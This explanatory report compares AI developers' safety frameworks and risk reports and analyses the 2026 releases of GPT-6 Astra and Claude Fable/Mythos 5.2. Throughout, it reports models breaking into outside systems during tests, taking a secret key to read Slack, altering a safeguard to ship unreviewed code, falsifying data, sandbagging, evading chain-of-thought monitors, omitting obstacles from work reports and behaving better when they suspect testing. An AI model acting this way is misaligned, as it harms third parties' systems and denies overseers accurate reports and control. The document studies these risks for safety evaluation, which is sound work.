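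Google DeepMind runs early tests designed to warn the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The third version of its framework extends these reviews to large-scale internal use for the levels that concern advanced AI research, because a model can do damage inside the company without being released.

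### OpenAI's rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it said dated mostly from December 2023. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was doing this because Astra appeared to be approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing.

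OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Any rule that ties safeguards to a capability estimate has this serious weakness, because an estimate that is too low can leave the developer without a safeguard it needs. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it no longer has to decide separately whether to monitor each one.

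OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. At publication, the company was still working on a framework to formalise these practices.

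OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review between stages. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. For use by staff, it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely. For public release, it names misuse and misalignment as separate dangers.

This order suits the way the risks arise. During a research run, no outside users can misuse the model, but the developer knows least about how it behaves, so it makes sense to contain it as though it might do all the harm it is capable of. The developer learns more about the model's ordinary behaviour as staff use it. The old framework's High level took effect at deployment, which was too late for a model that attacked another company during a test.

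### Anthropic's move from a threshold to an argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also began with thresholds. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that the policy had so far served mainly to prevent serious misuse by people. Its commitments on misalignment would begin only when a model passed a capability threshold. They wrote the report as practice for that point, and argued that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

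A threshold is only useful if a developer can tell when a model has crossed it, and by early 2026 Anthropic was finding this hard. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company explains that it did not want to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

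METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, shows how weak the evidence had become. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of its ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR did not find this conclusion adequately supported, and a survey of 16 colleagues is weak evidence for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold that is supposed to trigger major commitments.

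Version 3 of the RSP, in force since early 2026, relies more on written risk reports. Critics regard it as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin objects that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A written argument can address situations that nobody foresaw when a threshold was set, but it also gives a company more room to argue for what it already wants to do.

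### The chain of claims in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July. It covers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws for later models to use, copying itself out of the company's control, undermining research at other AI developers, and undermining decisions within major governments.

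The argument does not cover honest mistakes or careless code. An agent wiping a folder because it misread an instruction therefore does not affect the rating, even if this happens thousands of times.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misconduct that the company has reason to believe exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing would probably expose it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

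| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Likely |

To cover what this division leaves out, Anthropic also argues that its eight pathways are a sufficient list of threats, and that the risk from misalignment somebody deliberately builds into a model is low.

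Anthropic's argument depends almost entirely on a further claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate models and limit harm. Its evidence is that the models perform poorly when they have to reason without writing their thoughts down, leave incriminating plans out of their written reasoning, or disguise what they are doing. If the models can't hide misbehaviour, a clean record is good evidence that there is little of it.

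A clean test result is weaker evidence against misalignment if a misaligned model could hide during testing. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned, and that testing would expose 95% of such models if they couldn't hide. A clean result would lower the chance of misalignment to 0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 0.3%. If such models could hide well enough that testing would expose only 30% of them, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 3.6%.

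Covert ability also weakens the safeguards, which have to detect misconduct to stop it. If they would miss half the harm from a model that misbehaves openly and 90% from one that is skilled at hiding it, the risk after a clean test is about 24 times as high for the second model. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert ability were false. The limitations it lists in the report include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that both capabilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow.

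A model that was good at acting covertly might also hide that ability when tested for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim that the models have little covert ability is probably true for now, but doubts that the evidence proves much. A poor score would be more convincing if the models had first been fine-tuned to bring out their best performance.

Anthropic's argument for its safeguards is partly statistical. A model trying to do serious harm would probably have to act many times, often where monitoring could detect it, and one detection might be enough for staff to intervene. If each action had an independent 20% chance of detection, ten actions would produce at least one detection 89% of the time. But a single irreversible act would escape detection 80% of the time, and repeated acts in an unmonitored place would always escape it. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible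 threats in a separate part of the argument.

Mowshowitz's best objection concerns context-dependent misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident it is not in a test, or when it has a rare chance to gain a great deal. Few inputs would trigger this misalignment, but it would appear exactly when it was most dangerous. Redwood Research makes a related criticism in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. An AI might consider an ambitious, harmful strategy only once it was clearly at work on a real task, and the tendency could then spread during deployment. Auditors would find little beforehand, so the model would not need the skill to deceive them, and showing that it is bad at hiding would give limited reassurance.

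### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In some of these, Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic later examined those cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

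Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. The company had become less confident in the whole argument after models behaved in a way that its earlier tests had not predicted, so no single measurement changed the rating. This was a sensible response. A simple threshold could not have produced it, because none of the incidents depended on a model crossing a new level of skill.

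The wording makes the change hard to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and he was inclined to say "medium". He also notes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated as low. The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its components, so its rating could hardly have been lower than "low".

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that risk was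 low. Outside agreement has some value, but reviewers who see only a company's own account can check its reasoning much better than its facts.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more private data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

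Anthropic believed they had not. One of its tests, CoBench, measures the share of past problems from the company's own work that a model can diagnose correctly. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. But a model could double the pace of research well before it could replace every researcher, so the gap between Model 2's score and 85% is only indirect evidence about the threshold.

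The disagreement has practical consequences even though both sides rate the risk as low. By the time models reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished ambitious work on security, built comprehensive records of its AI development, and established systematic assessments of how Claude tends to behave. A capability threshold would thus trigger work on propensity. If METR's suspicion is right, some of that work was already due in July. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had also reworded this threshold and the one for new biological weapons in the RSP. The biological weapons threshold now focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers that too narrow because a model could contribute more than expertise.

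### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign the code must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

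An appendix lists capabilities and propensities separately among the sources of these risks. The capabilities include offensive hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intentions, using capabilities in harmful ways, making things up, unreliable performance, disregard for the law, and resistance to having goals changed. Another list covers conditions around the model, such as the tools it can use, how easily people can remove its safeguards, and how many people use it.

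This list is broader than the misalignment argument in Anthropic's report because it includes unreliability. An agent that loses files through incompetence has the kind of propensity the code describes. But the code concerns only systemic risks, so a developer would have to take the problem into account only if it could lead to harm on a very large scale.

The code also uses the word "elicitation" for both measures. Developers have to use methods that are at least state of the art to bring out a model's capabilities, propensities and effects. They must minimise the chance that they underestimate the model or that it deceives its testers. Testing has to match the skill and resources of the attackers relevant to a given risk, which gives an estimate of elicited capability, C(A). It also has to match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent tools and scaffolds, which gives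 an estimate of default propensity, P(D).

Developers must define risk tiers in terms of capability to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may add propensities, numerical risk estimates or other measures. The code names propensity as a source of risk but lets developers leave it out of the tiers. Developers must also include a safety margin, and can go ahead only if they judge each systemic risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. Because they must judge each risk separately, they can't use the kind of average that let both invented agents through, and excellent resistance to manipulation would not excuse an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

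OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one company applies these duties. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed to the public and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. A model still in a research run may belong to neither group.

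### Whether capability alone should decide

Some of these rules use capability as the threshold test because it is harder to fake than good behaviour. A model cannot complete a task beyond its ability, so one that writes a working exploit has shown that it can. But a model may behave well only when there are signs that it is being monitored. A model can also underperform on purpose, though testers can often undo this with a little training. They have no equally good way to find out how a model would behave unobserved.

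Developers can also measure capability before anyone outside uses the model, whereas propensity depends on jobs and settings that may not exist yet. A few successful attempts are enough to show that a model has passed a capability threshold, but showing that a catastrophe is very rare takes millions of sessions without one.

Commercial pressure is another reason to prefer capability thresholds. A developer can train a model on scenarios that resemble a behavioural test, which raises the model's score without much improving its conduct. The developer has less reason to make the model worse at programming to stay below a cyber threshold, because customers pay for that skill. It could still test the model carelessly, so a commitment to full elicitation is very important for capability thresholds.

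The arguments against gating releases on capability alone have become stronger as models have improved. Once every leading model is above the top threshold, the gate gives the same result for all of them. Suppose two hosted agents are both at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and have equally good safeguards against attackers, but one attacks systems outside its task a hundred times as often as the other. Their capability scores don't reflect this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone whose systems the agents can reach.

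Tests can also become too easy before a model reaches a threshold, as happened with Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The decision then depends on staff surveys and judgement, and capability loses much of its advantage in objectivity. A company under pressure to release may also find reasons to change the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honour it even then, since a commitment offers little protection if developers abandon it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

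The most important objection is that serious accidents don't always require high skill. An agent with mediocre abilities but wide permissions can delete a company's records, and a rule that requires developers to examine behaviour only when an agent has dangerous capabilities would let them release it without that examination. A separate limit on accidents for agents at every skill level would close this gap. Because these accidents are much more common than catastrophes, developers could check whether agents meet this limit with a practical number of test sessions and then with data from real use.

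Capability alone is a much better guide for an open-weight release. Once others retrain the published model, the developer's measurements of its behaviour may apply to a version that few people are running. The developer therefore has good reason to decide against release if the elicited capability score is high, even if the model behaved well in testing.

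## Two releases in 2026: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both companies used their findings on dangerous capability mainly to decide who could use which functions, and relied more on their findings about the models' own conduct when deciding whether to release the models.

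Testers ran several versions of each model, and each result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI reports results from at least four versions of Astra.

| Version of Astra | How it differs from the standard product | What testers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Trained not to refuse | Biological design |
| Without production safeguards | Keeps its refusal training but runs without filters and monitors | Jailbreaks, and staying within limits |
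| Daybreak Blue | Allows vetted defenders to do more security work | Writing exploits |
| Standard | No difference | How much security help ordinary users can get |

### Why OpenAI judged Astra Critical

In early August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level, whereas it had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

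The best evidence came from attacks on real software. Experts at OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it the source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or point it towards weak spots. Astra could direct up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The build it attacked lacked some of the released browser's protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took at most 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

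Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them.

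The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's first criterion for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while its experts describe success on two, so the rating goes somewhat beyond what the tests demonstrated. Erring in that direction was sensible, because test results give only a lower limit on a model's skill, and Astra broke into each of those two systems in less than two days.

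The rating changed how OpenAI handled Astra internally as well as the terms of its release. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, delayed parts of its development, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

### Biology scores and refusals

In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical. One of the tests for High has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, and refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 16 more. OpenAI counts those 16 as successes, which raises the score to 90%. Leaving them out gives 86%. Someone who read only the raw score would think Astra had missed the threshold, but most of its lost marks came from refusals and limited answers.

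The tests for Critical assess whether a model could help an expert design something new, for instance by predicting how mutations change a protein. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on these tests, and Astra stayed below all four thresholds. On the protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the other version 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60, so refusals don't explain the low result.

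Sandbagging could also produce low scores. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could hide it from monitors built to detect this. Transformer, a news site, reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. Sandbagging matters little for the cyber rating, since Astra had already shown enough skill to reach the top level, but it matters much more in biology, where OpenAI's decision not to require stronger safeguards depended on low scores. Astra also scored 0% on an older protein-binding test on which Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring that test because of design flaws, and one odd score is not good evidence of sandbagging, but testers should investigate such results.

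### Who got the strongest cyber functions

OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then extended access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

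The exploit results in OpenAI's announcement came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get. But the 2.4% figure would understate what an attacker could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

For everyone else, the safeguards have to withstand people who try to get round them. Without production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. If Astra's failures were independent, an attacker who tried ten of these prompts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful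 answer.

OpenAI therefore also attacked the model together with its filters, using at least 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Its testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which real attackers can't do. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes skill and money, but OpenAI expects some general-purpose jailbreaks will always exist.

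Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted some disruption for legitimate users. The limits also block some work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems, and the monitors can stop long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Whether Astra stays within its instructions

OpenAI ran most of its tests of Astra's conduct without production safeguards, to measure the model's own tendencies. In one test, a second AI system blocked a risky command, and testers recorded whether the model tried to get around the block. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the model met a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly when little was at stake.

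A third test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. The model had to solve some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and testers had hidden a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that it was not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. This large difference doesn't measure how much safer Sol's customers became by switching to Astra, because they had never used a version of Sol without safeguards.

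The measured improvement in simulated office work depends on the version. The tasks involved email, sales software and web browsing, with ambiguous instructions and many chances to make a mistake.

| Harmful outcomes in office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With rules on when to ask the user first (the default) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The model alone improved more than fivefold, but users receive the version with the rules, which improved less than threefold. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so neither 3% figure shows how often accidents happen in ordinary office work.

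The closest thing to such a rate comes from a replay of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff. Each model wrote the final turn of the task using the software and instructions of the released Codex product, while another AI system simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs, about 1 in 1,600, and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code.

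That replay is more useful for estimating accidents than a clean score on a planted trap, because it includes failures in work people wanted done. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and customers' work may differ. The monitor also based its labels on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 50% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 68, and misconduct would have fallen by a quarter instead of by half.

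### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result than OpenAI did from its trap test. The institute simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into somebody else's project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

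Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test offered only two planted targets. The institute's figures suggest that telling the model clearly what it may attack prevents most of this behaviour. They do not establish how often Astra would attack a real target, since the model often considered that the exercise might be simulated. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

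Apollo Research tested Astra for three days. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence of good alignment, because the testing was short and Astra often wrote that it was in a test. OpenAI revised its wording six days after the release to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

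### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists better alignment and weaker monitorability among the main findings on Astra. One of OpenAI's main ways to catch misconduct is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The UK institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. In 93% of samples, Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain, up from 48%. A model with these skills could do more harm without leaving a written trace. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else.

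OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company considers alignment the main protection against misconduct and monitoring an additional one. Some of the evidence of good alignment, such as the replay of coding tasks, depends on reading the model's reasoning, which weakens this argument.

The company also extended its internal monitoring for misconduct to customers who use Astra with tools. The system can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm may happen before the pause. It also can't automatically pause some requests from outside software, because nothing links them into a single conversation.

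### The claim about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI also wrote that, based on retrospective tests, the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Astra had no part in that incident. The claim is plausible because the agents were writing exploits, and filters that block such work would probably have interrupted them early. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no figures, such as how many times it repeated the scenario, and did not identify which safeguard stopped the agents.

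Even if the claim is true, it applies only to people who use the model with those safeguards on. OpenAI had switched the safeguards off for the test that led to the break-in, and Daybreak Blue relaxes some of them for defenders. OpenAI's decision to isolate and monitor its own tests therefore addresses the cause more directly than better public filters would.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after Astra's release. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, as High in cybersecurity, but it rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, which led the company to increase monitoring and alignment checks.

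Resistance to jailbreaks got worse in some tests, so OpenAI made both new models refuse more high-risk requests. On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He would be right if the models behave better when they recognise a test, which seems likely, but the scores alone can't establish this. The jailbreak results are easier to interpret. A newer model can lose a protection that its predecessor had, so developers have to repeat these tests for every release, including small updates.

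### One Anthropic model in two forms

Anthropic started releasing one model in two forms in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient to release such a model publicly. The November versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology so that everyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

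Mythos and Fable have the same underlying skill, but the most an attacker could get from each is different. Testing Mythos gives a fair idea of what someone could do with Fable after defeating its extra safeguards, but not of how hard those safeguards are to defeat. Fable might score low on dangerous tasks only because of its filters. With Fable 5, blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8, so a low score could come partly from that model.

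Mythos is also easy to confuse with a version that has no safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) says that Mythos 5.2 lacks Fable's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive. The distinction matters for some of the most alarming results. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it was not estimating what approved customers could do with the released product.

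Mythos 5.1 also powered Claude Security, a product open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A list of who may use Mythos directly therefore leaves out some customers who benefit from its abilities, though a product built for a narrow purpose can limit what they do with those abilities.

### Known and novel biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The concern is that many more people could then carry out an attack. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main limit on developing new weapons. With that help, a small, capable group could create a weapon that existing defences don't cover.

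Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It had already said that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September, it treated the less powerful Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to that model's system card. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

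For this judgement, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with Mythos 5.2. One task concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Across these two tasks, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

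The results were much less impressive, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited studies that were only loosely relevant. A model that produces impractical plans has not replaced the best experts, even if it saves them three weeks of work. This supports Anthropic's decision, although estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

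Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance. Somebody may eventually find a way round the models' poor judgement, and the slow rise in scores before then would have given little warning.

Suppose, for example, that a project needs three skills, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 5% of the time. Its average score is 62%, but it completes the whole project only 4% of the time. If a better scaffold raises the weakest skill to 80%, the average rises to 87%, while the chance of completing the project rises to 65%, sixteen times as high. Testers would probably detect such a jump with Anthropic's feasibility score if they had the better scaffold, but they would miss it if somebody invented the scaffold after the release.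 In that case, Anthropic could still strengthen Fable's safeguards and withdraw Mythos from some customers, because it hosts both.

Mowshowitz disagrees more strongly with the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's early warning threshold in August had been a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The estimate is so close to that threshold that the decision depends heavily on how the company defines and measures progress.

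### How the alignment findings entered Anthropic's decision

Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. The alignment findings were a check on releasing the model in either form, while the cyber and biology findings determined how the two forms would differ. Careful vetting of Mythos customers reduces misuse, but it does not stop an agent from attacking the wrong company during a legitimate security test.

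In June, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and found a low level, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. The assessment did not reveal that the model could publish malicious software, which it did in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 publishes harmful content to public software registries.

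Mythos and Fable share the same tendencies, but their accident rates can differ because their users give them different work. Suppose both attack a wrong target in 1 of every 1,000 hacking jobs and do something equally harmful in 1 of every 100,000 other jobs. If hacking makes up 1% of Fable's work and half of Mythos's, Fable's overall accident rate is about 2 per 100,000 jobs and Mythos's is about 50. Fable's filters would probably widen the gap by blocking some of the hacking jobs. Using Fable's record to estimate Mythos's accident rate would then underestimate it by a factor of at least 25.

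The "low" rating also depends on how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told it was in a benchmark. If that effect is typical, Anthropic's audits could make the model look considerably safer than it is when customers use it.
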